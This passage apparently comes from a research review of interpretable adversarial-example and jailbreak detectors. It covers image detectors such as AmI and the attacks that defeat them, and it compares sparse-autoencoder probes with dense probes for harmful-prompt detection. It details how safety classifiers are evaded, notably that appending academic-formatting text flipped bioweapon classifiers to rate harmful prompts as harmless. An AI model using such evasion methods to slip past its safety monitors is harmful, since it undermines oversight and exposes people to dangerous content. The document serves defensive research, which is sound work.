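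Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* that attackers and simple saliency maps use the same gradients. They argue that an attack therefore changes the pixels with the largest gradients most and leaves an abnormal map. As evidence, they erased the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients from attacked images, which cut the success rate of three attacks from 100% to between 64% and 67%. Erasing random pixels would be a useful comparison, since perturbations are often fragile and random erasure might disrupt them too. The argument also fits FGSM poorly, because FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount.

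The X-Ensemble detector computes four gradient-based maps of the classifier's prediction. It gives each map to its own convolutional network and the original image to a fifth. A random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees, then combines the five networks' outputs. One of the maps comes from guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks, so the network that receives it may be learning more from the image than from the explanation.

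Wang and colleagues report better accuracy than competing defences on three image datasets. They chose a random forest partly because it has no gradient for an attacker to use. This blocks only the most direct attack, since attacks built on a substitute model with gradients may still transfer to the forest.

### Sensitivity to concepts

Other detectors try to use explanations that people can put into words. *Interpretable Adversarial Example Detection via High-Level Concept Activation Vector* (Li, Tan and colleagues) describes one that measures how the classifier responds to concepts such as a minibus's wheels or a cat's fur.

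The method first cuts clean images of a class into patches and groups similar patches, so that one group might consist mostly of wheels. Each group is a concept. For each concept C, a linear classifier learns to separate the activations that its patches produce from those that random images produce. The direction at right angles to the boundary, v_C, is the concept activation vector. The method then measures how quickly the score h_k of the predicted class k would rise if the activations f(x) moved in that direction:

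S = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v_C.

A large S means that adding more of the concept would strongly support the prediction. For clean pictures of bananas, the three most important concepts were parts of the banana, while for attacked ones the most important was the background. A second linear classifier uses these sensitivities to decide whether an image is an attack.

Li and colleagues tested the detector on 100 ImageNet classes with three image classifiers and eight standard attacks, none of them adaptive. Each class had 800 clean and 800 attacked images. The detector's average accuracy was between 95.6% and 98.0%, depending on the image classifier. With GoogLeNet, it correctly labelled every Siberian husky image as clean or attacked, and the five most important concepts all differed between the clean and attacked images. For stingrays, its worst class, accuracy was 89.4% and only one of the five concepts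 differed.

The test may have been much easier than it looks. For each class, Li and colleagues appear to have used attacked copies of that class's own images and measured sensitivity to that class's concepts. They also discarded images that the image classifier got wrong before any attack. If so, the classifier labelled every clean husky "husky", for example, and every attacked husky something else, and a rule that flagged every image not labelled "husky" would have scored 100%. A deployed detector can't use this rule, because it isn't given an image's true class. A fairer test would compare real huskies with attacked images of other things that the classifier labels "husky".

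### Attacks Meet Interpretability

The best-known attempt to detect attacks through nameable attributes is AmI, a detector for face recognition that Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*. They reasoned that a classifier recognises an ordinary face by its eyes, nose and mouth. An adversarial example barely changes these features, so they concluded that a wrong identification must come from neurons that don't represent anything people can perceive. AmI strengthens the neurons tied to facial attributes, weakens the rest and checks whether the classifier's answer changes.

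To find the neurons for noses, they replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and noted which neurons changed more than the median for their layer. Of these, they kept only the neurons that changed no more than the median when the original nose was copied onto other faces. They repeated this for ten photographs and for each eye and the mouth. They found fewer than 20 neurons per attribute in any layer, although some layers had 4,096.

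These neurons carried information about the attributes. Given only their activations, a small network could detect whether a photograph contained the attribute, with an accuracy of 93.5% to 99% on one dataset and 84.5% to 97.5% on another.

AmI runs each photograph through the original network, VGG-Face, and through a copy with the adjusted neurons. It flags the photograph as adversarial if their predictions differ. Across seven attacks, with 100 adversarial examples for each setting, it detected 94% of the adversarial examples on average and wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean photographs. Feature squeezing detected 55% of adversarial examples from the same attacks and wrongly flagged 23.3% of clean photographs.

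Some of Tao and colleagues' results suggest that detection did not depend mainly on the facial attributes. Against an attack that pastes a patch onto the photograph, strengthening the attribute neurons alone caught only 8% to 19% of adversarial images, while weakening the other neurons alone caught 94% to 97%. The weakening step also trims the edges of some layers' activation maps and stretches what remains, which could disrupt a delicate perturbation regardless of what the neurons represent. Leaving out the nose neurons hardly affected detection, although it raised the false positive rate to 27.4%. Testing a version that adjusted randomly chosen neurons would have helped to show how much the attributes mattered.

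Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced AmI's detection rate to 0%, below its false positive rate on clean photographs. Tao and colleagues hadn't stated in the original paper what an attacker could do, but they told Carlini privately that they had meant to allow each pixel to change by at most 0.01, about a third of the usual limit. He picked a wrong identity at random and altered a photograph within that limit until the original network confidently gave that identity. If AmI's adjusted network didn't give the same wrong answer, he tried again with another identity, and he eventually succeeded for every photograph.

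The median number of attempts was 25, which helps reconcile the two results. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 2.7%, so AmI would stop about 97% of single attempts, close to the 94% that Tao and colleagues measured. But an attacker needs only one success, and an attacker with a copy of the system can make the failed attempts in private. Carlini calls his attack oblivious to the defence because he generated each image without using AmI, although he did use AmI to choose which image to keep. He expected an attack designed against AmI to be far more efficient.

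Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, later defended AmI in part. They focused on β, a setting that controls how much AmI strengthens the attribute neurons. An activation v becomes

v′ = [2.15 − exp(−d/β)] · v,

where d is how far v lies above the minimum, measured in standard deviations. If d is 5, the published setting of β = 60 multiplies the activation by 1.23, while β = 5 multiplies it by 1.78.

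At β = 60, Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the published detection rates. For example, they caught 19% of one version of the patch attack, where Tao and colleagues had reported 97%. They matched the published rates exactly by choosing a different β for each attack, from 8 to 19, but a defender can't do this without knowing which attack is coming. They also generated 6,705 adversarial examples with Carlini's code. AmI caught none of the ones they tested when β was 60 and all of them when β was 5.

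This last result doesn't show that AmI withstands the attack, because the attack had selected images that evaded the detector at β = 60, and Ma and colleagues did not repeat the search at β = 5. They also don't report how many clean photographs AmI flags at β = 5, where the stronger adjustment might well change more correct answers. Their complaint that Carlini counted only missed attacks is fair to the extent that his 0% leaves out the failed attempts, but an attacker cares whether any attempt succeeds.

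The interpretability argument for AmI failed for two reasons. First, it assumed that correct predictions rest on features people understand, a premise that *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) still states when describing the method. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, correct predictions also rely on patterns people don't notice, so a detector would have to judge how much reliance on them is unusual. Second, AmI checks only whether two networks agree, not what a prediction rests on. The networks share the same weights, so a sufficiently confident attack on one can fool the other. Tao and colleagues had shown that certain neurons track noses in ordinary photographs, but not that an attacker would have to change the nose to change those neurons' activations.

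### Manipulating the prediction and explanation together

These detectors depend on attacks disturbing the explanation, but attackers can try to avoid disturbing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, searched for small changes to an image that would produce both a chosen wrong label and a chosen saliency map. Their attacks used full access to the classifier and the explanation method. They tested four main types of explanation method on standard image datasets and tasks such as skin cancer diagnosis. They report that an attacker could choose the label and the map almost at will. Some attacked images got the wrong label but had a map very similar to that of the clean original.

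Zhang and colleagues say this is partly because an explanation captures only part of what the classifier computes, so an attacker can change the rest. Evading a detector may be even easier, because the attacker needs only a map that the detector classifies as normal, not a particular one.

Zhang and colleagues also found that an attack on one type of explanation often failed against another, and suggested combining several types. X-Ensemble later did this with four gradient-based methods. Combining methods should make attacks harder, but an attacker who knows all the methods can target them all. Zhang and colleagues also proposed training the explanation method on such attacks, which narrowed the gap.

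Yang and colleagues tested their own detector on CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 5%, against a joint attack designed to fool the classifier, keep the spread of attributions low and change the image as little as possible. Against the simplest version of the detector, which measures the spread only at the output, the attack fooled both the classifier and the detector on 93% of images. The average change to the image grew only from 0.31 to 0.43 in Euclidean distance. Against ML-LOO with the interquartile range, the attack fooled both on 36% of images, with an average change of 1.07.

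The multi-layer version clearly makes attacks harder, but 36% probably underestimates what an attacker could achieve. The interquartile range has no useful gradient, so Yang and colleagues had the attack reduce the standard deviation instead, assuming the two were roughly proportional. When ML-LOO used the standard deviation, the same approach fooled both the classifier and the detector on 52% of images. Some of the difference may therefore come from the attack targeting a substitute statistic rather than from a stronger defence.

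### Whether these detectors are interpretable

A detector that takes explanations as input is interpretable only if a person can also understand what it does with them. The simplest version of ML-LOO has a rule anyone can follow, but the rule ignores where the attributions fall in the image, which is what people would look at. Shuffling the attributions among the pixels would leave the interquartile range unchanged, so an alarm shows that the prediction was sensitive to small changes but not which part of the image was responsible. The full version is harder to follow because it adds learned weights for many neurons whose roles are not identified.

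AmI's rule is just as easy to follow, since an alarm means that the two networks classified the face as different people. But the alarm doesn't show which facial feature, such as an eye or the nose, is suspicious. The concept detector comes closest to an explanation in words, because its final classifier is linear and an analyst can see which concepts contributed most to a score. But a computer assembles the concepts as numbered groups of patches, so someone has to look at each group and name it, and the name may not match what the classifier responds to.

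X-Ensemble passes its maps to convolutional networks that are as opaque as any other deep detector. The SHAP detector is hardly easier to interpret. Its network has three hidden layers and nearly 200,000 weights, and its inputs are the contributions of unlabelled neurons. An analyst could try to explain an alarm by applying SHAP again, this time to the detector itself. This might show that the alarm came mainly from neuron 41's unusual contribution to the score for "cat", but the analyst would still not know what neuron 41 represents.

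## Whether readability costs detection

Where the data have meaningful features, Rudin rejects the argument that readable detectors must catch fewer attacks than deep ones. The argument rests on two premises, that readable detectors use a few simple features and that attacks leave complex traces, and both need qualifying.

A detector can be readable and still use many features. Drebin, which detects malicious Android apps, uses more than a million named features, such as the permission to send text messages. Nobody can keep the whole rule in mind, but an analyst can look up what any part of it refers to. Designers have to keep the rule short only if they want people to follow all of it, so the argument applies to short detectors rather than to every detector with named inputs.

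Some attacks leave more complex traces than others. Harder and colleagues' linear classifier, trained on Fourier magnitudes, detected FGSM easily but was nearly useless against Carlini–Wagner. Even when the traces are complex, a deep detector helps only if it learns traces that later attacks share. It can also learn patterns peculiar to its training set, and a more flexible detector can fit more of them.

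Small detectors have done well against static image attacks. FeatureLens beat both of its baselines, but its designers chose those baselines, and the three detectors differed in many ways besides readability. The effect of readability is easier to isolate in language models, because researchers can train a readable and an unreadable detector on the same activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

Language models seem to represent more concepts than a layer has activations, so each activation takes part in many concepts and has no clear meaning of its own. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations h as a longer list of features z, most of which are zero for any one input, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

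z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|, where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features.

Suppose a layer has two activations and the autoencoder has three features, whose directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) are evenly spaced around a circle. To encode h, the autoencoder multiplies it by each direction and sets negative results to zero. If h = (2, 0), the products are 2, −1 and −1, so z = (2, 0, 0). Decoding gives 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), which reconstructs h perfectly. If the first two features both occur at strength 1, h = (0.5, 0.87) and the products are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so decoding gives only half of h. Two activations can therefore represent three features as long as few occur together, but reconstruction is less accurate when they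 do. Trained autoencoders reduce these errors but don't eliminate them.

Training uses no labels, so the features start without names. To name one, researchers usually collect texts that activate it strongly and ask a language model what the texts have in common. The names can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

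A linear probe on 20 of these features has 20 weights, each on an input that people can try to name. The ordinary kind of probe, called a dense probe, takes the unnamed activations directly as input.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two kinds of probe detect prompts with harmful intent. They expected a probe with few features to do better on unfamiliar prompts because it would ignore accidental patterns that a dense probe might pick up.

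Their training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. They added four jailbreaks to make some harmful requests harder to recognise. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, such as ones that ask only how many words a harmful request contains. They labelled each prompt by what the user wanted, whether or not the model complied. This gave 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation.

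The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources: AdvBench (another collection of harmful requests), an internal chat dataset, and a benchmark of toxic-sounding prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The team used two jailbreaks absent from training and two new ways to make a harmful-looking prompt harmless, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capital letters.

All the probes read layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The dense probe's AUROC was 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single sparse feature couldn't even fit the training set. Probes with about 20 features could, and they did almost perfectly on validation prompts too, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the shifted set. (The summary gives the figure of 20. According to the detailed results, five features were enough to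 close most of the gap to the dense probe.)

The original autoencoder was not trained on real conversations with the model. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned it on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap. Part of the remaining gap comes from information lost in the autoencoder's reconstruction. A dense probe on the original autoencoder's full reconstruction ĥ scored only 0.002 below the probe on the raw activations when the test prompts resembled the training data, but 0.048 below it on the shifted set. Fine-tuning reduced the difference on the shifted set to 0.039.

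The results were the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted, and they came to doubt their reasoning. Using few features protects a probe against noise, meaning patterns that occur in the training examples by chance. Noise was hardly a problem with 4,046 examples, since the probes that fitted the training set also did well on validation prompts. A shifted set mainly exposes spurious patterns, which hold throughout the original data but fail elsewhere, and a single feature can capture a spurious pattern as easily as harmful intent.

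In an early version of the data, for example, a feature that responded to question marks was among the best, because Alpaca contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. A detector built on that feature alone would have missed harmful questions.

Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may also not reduce to a few simple concepts. That would support the claim that attacks leave complex traces, but only in a limited sense, because a weighted sum of activations was enough to detect the attacks. The evidence was apparently spread over many activations, and a probe with few features used too little of it.

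Marks, who had earlier used sparse features to correct a biased classifier, objects that this experiment tests whether rules with few concepts generalise better, not whether autoencoders find good concepts. He thinks such rules might fail to generalise better even with a perfect autoencoder. He would consider it a fairer test of interpretability to let people inspect the features and exclude those that look irrelevant. This is a good objection, because a procedure that selects 20 features automatically doesn't use their names. But it only affects what we can conclude about autoencoders. Anyone who wants a short detector still faces the same loss on the shifted set.

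### A broader comparison

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on a front page. They started with five ordinary methods, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network, and picked whichever did best on validation data. They then tested whether including probes with 16 or 128 sparse features among the options would improve the final results.

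With plentiful, balanced data, the researcher would have picked a sparse probe for 14 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. Sparse probes gave no consistent advantage when data were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data came from a different distribution than the training data, they often generalised worse than logistic regression.

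One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature with a fitting name had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test prompts into French. The feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Nothing in its name indicated that it was restricted to English, so an analyst would have had no reason to expect the failure. A feature called "requests for weapons" could have a similar gap, and attackers would look for it.

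Kantamneni and colleagues also tried something close to what Marks proposes, with a language model in place of a person. The model ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. On two of three tasks, this raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. All eight features seemed necessary for the third task.

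Most of these tasks don't involve attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about detectors. Dense probes can also fail on unfamiliar data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) considers layers that represent more factors than they have activations. In such a layer, a dense probe trained on inputs that combine factors 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, can fit them well but fail badly on inputs that combine 1 and 3. A new jailbreak used with a familiar kind of request is also a new combination, so the near-perfect result on Google DeepMind's two held-out jailbreaks may not extend to all other jailbreaks.

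Weak baselines can distort such comparisons, sometimes in favour of the readable method. Anthropic had reported that classifiers on sparse features slightly outperformed dense ones, with a lead on translated text, though its decision trees did worse. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the dense baseline was weak. Both classifiers used the highest value that each feature or activation reached anywhere in the prompt. This suits sparse features, which are mostly zero, but works poorly for raw activations.

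When Kantamneni and colleagues gave sparse probes this advantage over an ordinary dense probe, their share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6% of tasks. After the researchers added a dense probe that learns which tokens to attend to, it fell to 8.7%. (The percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper mentions 60, so each figure depends on very few tasks.)

### Sparse features inside defences

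Sparse features have done better in defences that change how the model behaves. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's features on the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. The method selected the features that the jailbreak consistently changed and shifted them back while the model was answering. On all four models tested, this gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than applying the same kind of shift to raw activations, including on types of attack absent from training.

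Assogba and colleagues' defence often needed tens or hundreds of sparse features. They selected the features with a statistical test, so nobody had to read the labels. They also show that the whole intervention amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activations. The finished defence is therefore as hard to read as a dense one, even though they used sparse features to build it.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. Across six models, the median success rate of one automated jailbreak attack fell from 55% to 19%, and another's fell from 19% to 10%. According to the main text, the attacks targeted each model with the autoencoder in place, but a caption describes the same figures as a transfer test, which would be weaker evidence.

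In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, sparser autoencoders gave more protection against attacks transferred from the undefended model. These attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time when about 11 features were active at once and 21.2% when about 310 were. Sparser reconstructions usually lose more information, so the protection may come from disrupting a delicate attack, as smoothing an image can, and have little to do with what the features mean. Researchers could check this by adding random errors to the activations that are the same size as the reconstruction errors.

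*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) also reports that removing certain sparse directions made a language model more resistant to harmful adversarial inputs without reducing its general reasoning ability. All three results suggest that sparse features are useful for security, but none compares a readable detector with a deep one.

### Why short detectors can be easier to evade

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of the suspicious features in an input and flags the input if the total is 6 or more. If the detector uses two features, each with a weight of 5, an attack that contains both gets a score of 10, but removing either one lowers the score to 5 and the detector misses the attack. If it instead uses ten features, each with a weight of 1, an attack that contains all ten also gets a score of 10, but the attacker has to remove five of them to get below 6. A static test would show no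 difference between the two detectors on this attack.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, analysed this weakness for linear detectors. If an attacker adds or removes K features, the average fall in the score per change is at most

(1/K)(|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎|) ≤ max |wⱼ|,

where w₍₁₎ is the largest weight in absolute value, w₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. A cap on the largest weight therefore limits what each change can achieve. It also pushes the detector to spread its weights over many features, which Demontis and colleagues describe as a trade-off between security and sparsity.

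They tested the idea on Drebin by training an ordinary linear SVM and a capped version, Sec-SVM, on the same 10,000 features, then attacking both with full knowledge of the weights. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless apps, changing two features cut the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%. Cutting Sec-SVM's rate that far took 15 changes. Without attacks, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM.

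Spreading weight evenly across features helps only when each change takes the attacker some effort. If ten features all respond to English words, an attacker could remove them all by translating the prompt. An attacker who makes enough changes can also give a malicious app almost the same features as a harmless one, and Demontis and colleagues point out that no learning algorithm could then separate the two. The remedy is to choose features that attackers find hard to change.

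Spreading the weights doesn't help against small changes to every feature either. If an attacker lowers each feature by ε, the score falls by ε times the sum of the weights, which is 10ε for both detectors in the example. FGSM makes small changes like this to every pixel. FeatureLens fits neither case exactly, because the attacker changes pixels rather than features, and each pixel affects many of the 51 features.

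### Whether even explanations predict robustness

Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, asked whether a defender could recognise this weakness from a detector's explanations, without running attacks. They measured how evenly an explanation spreads its attributions over m features:

E = 2/(m − 1) × [m − (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₘ)],

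where Fₖ is the share of the total that belongs to the k largest attributions. E is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and 1 when all features have equal shares. With m = 10, the detector with two weights of 5 gets 0.11 and the one with ten weights of 1 gets 1.

They then computed E for malicious apps and correlated it with how well five classifiers withstood attacks on those apps. For attributions that multiply each feature's gradient by its value, the correlation on one dataset ranged from 0.47 for ridge regression to 0.80 for an SVM with a Gaussian kernel. On a newer dataset, it was 0.61 for Sec-SVM but only 0.18 for ridge regression. Plain gradients were unreliable. A linear classifier's gradient is the same for every app, and the correlation for the Gaussian SVM on the newer dataset was −0.78.

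Evenness therefore predicted robustness moderately well in this setting, but the reason is unclear. The attackers only added features, because removing them can break an app, but the attributions covered only features already present, so they didn't show the weights that the attackers used. An app with many moderately suspicious features probably has both an even explanation and a high score, and a high score takes more additions to bring down. If so, the defender could have learned much the same from the score. Melis and colleagues also limit their claim to attacks that change a few present-or-absent features.

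Their examples show that even weights make an explanation harder to read. For one malicious app, the ten largest attributions made up about 62% of the total for the Gaussian SVM and 34% for Sec-SVM. For another, Sec-SVM's ten largest made up only about 9%, so an analyst who read only those ten would have missed most of the reasons for the detection, even though every feature had a name.

### False alarms and cost

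Smith et al. and Kantamneni et al. both measured their probes by AUROC, so the gap between sparse and dense probes might be much larger or smaller at the strict thresholds that deployed detectors need.

Cunningham and colleagues did set a strict threshold, calibrating their detectors to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. At this low false alarm rate, linear probes resisted recorded jailbreaks about as well as fine-tuned language models did. Using a simple formula therefore reduced detection little, at least on static attacks. But the probes use unnamed activations, so this doesn't show that named features would do as well.

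Simple formulas also need less computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Sparse features add computation, but not necessarily much. Computing all of an autoencoder's 131,000 features from 4,096 activations takes about a billion operations per token. If each feature has its own fixed threshold, a detector that uses only 20 of them can skip the rest and needs about 164,000 operations. Training the autoencoder takes more computation than this. Other readable designs, such as the simplest version of ML-LOO, are slow to run.

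### The case for small detectors

Small detectors can still generalise better when the training labels are unreliable, because they have less capacity to fit the errors. Kantamneni and colleagues found an example in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. By the majority vote of three language models, about a quarter of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, a single sparse feature judged grammar better than a probe with 128 features, which did much better than logistic regression on the activations.

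The single feature's advantage on wrongly labelled sentences could matter for jailbreak detectors, because jailbreak datasets often take their labels from imperfect automatic judges. However, the three classifiers had about the same accuracy across all the sentences, so the single feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Its overall advantage would grow or shrink with the share of wrong labels.

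Small detectors are also easier to debug. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with dense probes alone, unless they had read through the data. They corrected the formatting before the final comparison, which probably helped the dense probe as well, so its near-perfect score partly depended on a readable tool. Dense probes can still be debugged. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues discovered through a sparse feature for punctuation that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They later got the same clue by running an ordinary probe over millions of tokens and checking where it scored highest.

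A team could therefore use sparse features to find faults in its training data, then deploy a dense probe trained on the corrected data. This would avoid the loss of detection that Smith and colleagues measured, but analysts still could not read the deployed detector's alarms.

### Missing comparisons

The main thing missing from the evidence is a comparison of readable and deep detectors under equally strong adaptive attacks. Attackers have defeated both kinds. Carlini reduced AmI's detection rate to zero, and Metzen and colleagues brought their own deep detector close to chance. But these attacks differed in budget, target and effort, so we can't tell from them which kind is harder to evade. FeatureLens reports no adaptive attack, and neither Smith and colleagues nor Kantamneni and colleagues attacked their probes. Saiyed and colleagues cite evidence that small changes to an input can manipulate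 sparse features, which makes such a test more urgent.

A useful experiment would train detectors on 5, 20, 100 and all of the features in one set, using the same data. Researchers would attack each detector with a method designed for it, using the same budget and number of attempts, and compare detection rates at the same low false alarm rate. Including versions with capped weights would separate the effect of having few features from the effect of relying heavily on a few.

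Making the attacks equally strong would be hard. Using only gradient attacks would make decision trees, which have no gradients, look safer than they are. For jailbreaks, human testers would need similar amounts of time and experience with each detector. They would also need to know how each one works, including the names and weights of a readable detector's features, since a real attacker might learn them too.

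## What inspecting a detector's triggers can find

A developer may want a readable detector, even if it catches fewer attacks, to see what it has learned. Google DeepMind's team, for example, found the question marks in its training data through a sparse feature. People inspect detectors by ranking the features that matter most across many inputs, working out which features triggered a particular alarm, or removing a feature to see what changes.

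### Rankings, explanations and removal tests

Suppose a detector gives a prompt 4 points for mentioning a weapon and 2 points for using only capital letters, and flags prompts with at least 4 points. Capitals never affect the verdict, because a prompt can reach 4 points only by mentioning a weapon. If a flagged prompt has both features, removing the capitals leaves 4 points and the prompt is still flagged, whereas removing the weapon leaves 2 points and the prompt passes. Yet an explanation of the alarm would attribute 2 of the prompt's 6 points to capitals. Capitals can also rank first by average contribution. If 1% of prompts mention weapons and 10% use only capitals, weapons add 0.04 points to the average prompt and capitals add 0.2.

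If a detector uses a written rule, reading the rule shows which property of the input triggers an alarm. In a trained detector, features overlap and their names are guesses, so neither a feature ranking nor an attribution shows that a particular property caused an alarm. Testing that requires changing the property, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and running the detector again.

Attributions for the same detector and file also vary with the analyst's choices. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) points out that an analyst has to choose what counts as a feature, what replaces a missing feature and which background examples to compare with.

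Removal tests also involve choices, and each kind of test shows something different. Editing the input shows whether the detector responds to a cue in real text. Setting a feature to zero inside a trained detector shows how much that detector uses it. Retraining without the feature shows whether other features can take its place.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, edited examples to test classifiers that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the odds of the label "contradiction" were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared, but this doesn't show that a classifier trained on the data relies on the word. They had a language model propose such surface patterns and kept those that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another model then rewrote examples to remove each pattern without changing the relation between the two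 sentences.

A classifier counted as relying on a pattern if removing the pattern lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label. BERT relied on 9 of 10 patterns, but RoBERTa relied on only 6. Both had learned from the same data, so analysing the data alone could not have revealed this difference. When an example contained more than one pattern, the rewriting model usually removed several at once, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of each pattern.

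A probe's accuracy doesn't show which cues it relies on. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes for a concept often classify accurately while relying heavily on cues that predict the concept but aren't necessary for it.

### Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers

The most instructive case of inspection comes from *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, the October 2024 Anthropic study whose baseline Kantamneni and colleagues criticised. In it, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described classifiers that detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

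One logistic regression used the features of a sparse autoencoder, and another used the raw activations of the same layer. Both were trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several other synthetic sets and one labelled "human". They performed about equally well. The sparse-feature classifier did slightly better on synthetic prompts, and the raw-activation classifier did slightly better on the human set in a test with a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

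The team looked at the texts that most strongly activated the sparse classifier's most important features. One feature had a large negative weight, so the classifier treated it as evidence that a prompt was harmless. It responded to instructions for formatting an academic paper, which have no obvious connection to whether a request is dangerous. The feature was active in 10% to 15% of the examples in three synthetic datasets, and most of those examples were harmless. The classifier had learned a real pattern in its training data, but one that an attacker could easily imitate.

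Bricken and colleagues then wrote three short texts in this style and added each to 300 harmful prompts, which made 900 altered prompts. Both classifiers had rated the original prompts as very likely harmful, but they rated almost all the altered ones as very likely harmless. The original prompts came from the training set, so the added text reversed the ratings of examples that the classifiers had been trained to label as harmful.

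A single feature can make a detector miss a harmful prompt if its weight is large enough. Suppose the harmful content of a prompt gives a logit of 6, or a probability of 99.8%. If a formatting feature subtracts 9, the logit falls to −3 and the probability to about 5%, although the harmful content is still there.

The team also looked for weaknesses in the dense classifier by examining the texts that most strongly triggered its most heavily weighted activations. This suggested adding polite phrases, but the classifier still flagged the vast majority of harmful prompts that contained them. Inspecting named features therefore found a much better attack on the dense classifier than inspecting that classifier directly. The comparison used only three texts on each side, and the polite phrases were much shorter, so length may explain part of the difference. The test also measured only how the classifiers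 labelled the altered prompts, not whether a language model would have given harmful answers to them.

In the removal test, Bricken and colleagues set the formatting feature to zero and retrained the sparse classifier. Performance fell on most synthetic datasets and stayed about the same on the human one. Several of the datasets evidently contained the same accidental pattern, so using it improved the scores. A developer who judged changes by those scores would have kept the feature that made the attack possible. The team doesn't report whether the retrained classifier withstood the attack, and it may have found other signs of academic formatting to rely on.

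A designer might instead forbid negative weights. The version of the classifier that did best on synthetic prompts used the highest value each feature reached anywhere in the prompt. Text added at the end can't reduce those values, so it can lower the score only by activating features with negative weights. Without such weights, however, the classifier couldn't use genuine evidence that a prompt is harmless, and would probably raise more false alarms.

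### Translated text, decision trees and residuals

Bricken and colleagues also tested how well the classifiers handled unfamiliar formats. They translated one synthetic dataset into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and converted some of it to base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The sparse classifier's AUROC was 0.96 and the dense one's was 0.90, a wider gap than on the untranslated prompts. In one example, shorthand spelling changed the dense classifier's classification of a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia, but not the sparse classifier's. The sparse classifier had an advantage in this test because its autoencoder had trained on data that was 90% biology.

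The team also tried decision trees, since a shallow tree is easier to follow than a long list of weights. Trees with five levels did worse than logistic regression, though trees using sparse features did better than trees using raw activations. One simplified tree used only three features, one for dangerous pathogens and two for steps in turning them into weapons. An attacker would find it harder to avoid these features than to add academic formatting, because the request itself concerns pathogens and weapons. Rudin calls for features like these in reply to the worry about gaming.

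Another result shows a limit of inspecting named features. The residual, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, has no named features, yet a classifier trained on it alone did about as well as the other two. Where the sparse features did worse than raw activations, adding the residual closed the gap. But someone who inspected only the named features of this combined detector would overlook the residual, which can detect harmful prompts about as well by itself.

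### What later studies confirm

Several later studies also found accidental cues by inspection. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature for strings of numbers could identify headlines from the Obama administration with an AUROC of 0.782. They also found that full stops marked AI-written text. *BlueGlass* (2025) examined an object detector for images and found a sparse feature that responded strongly to hands, which suggests that the model may sometimes use a nearby hand as a shortcut for recognising an object. A removal test would be needed to confirm this.

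Sparse features aren't always necessary for such discoveries. *Safety Mirage* (2025) looked for accidental cues in the data used to teach vision-language models to refuse unsafe questions by counting the first words of the questions. But Bricken and colleagues argue that counting words misses high-level patterns, which may include academic formatting.

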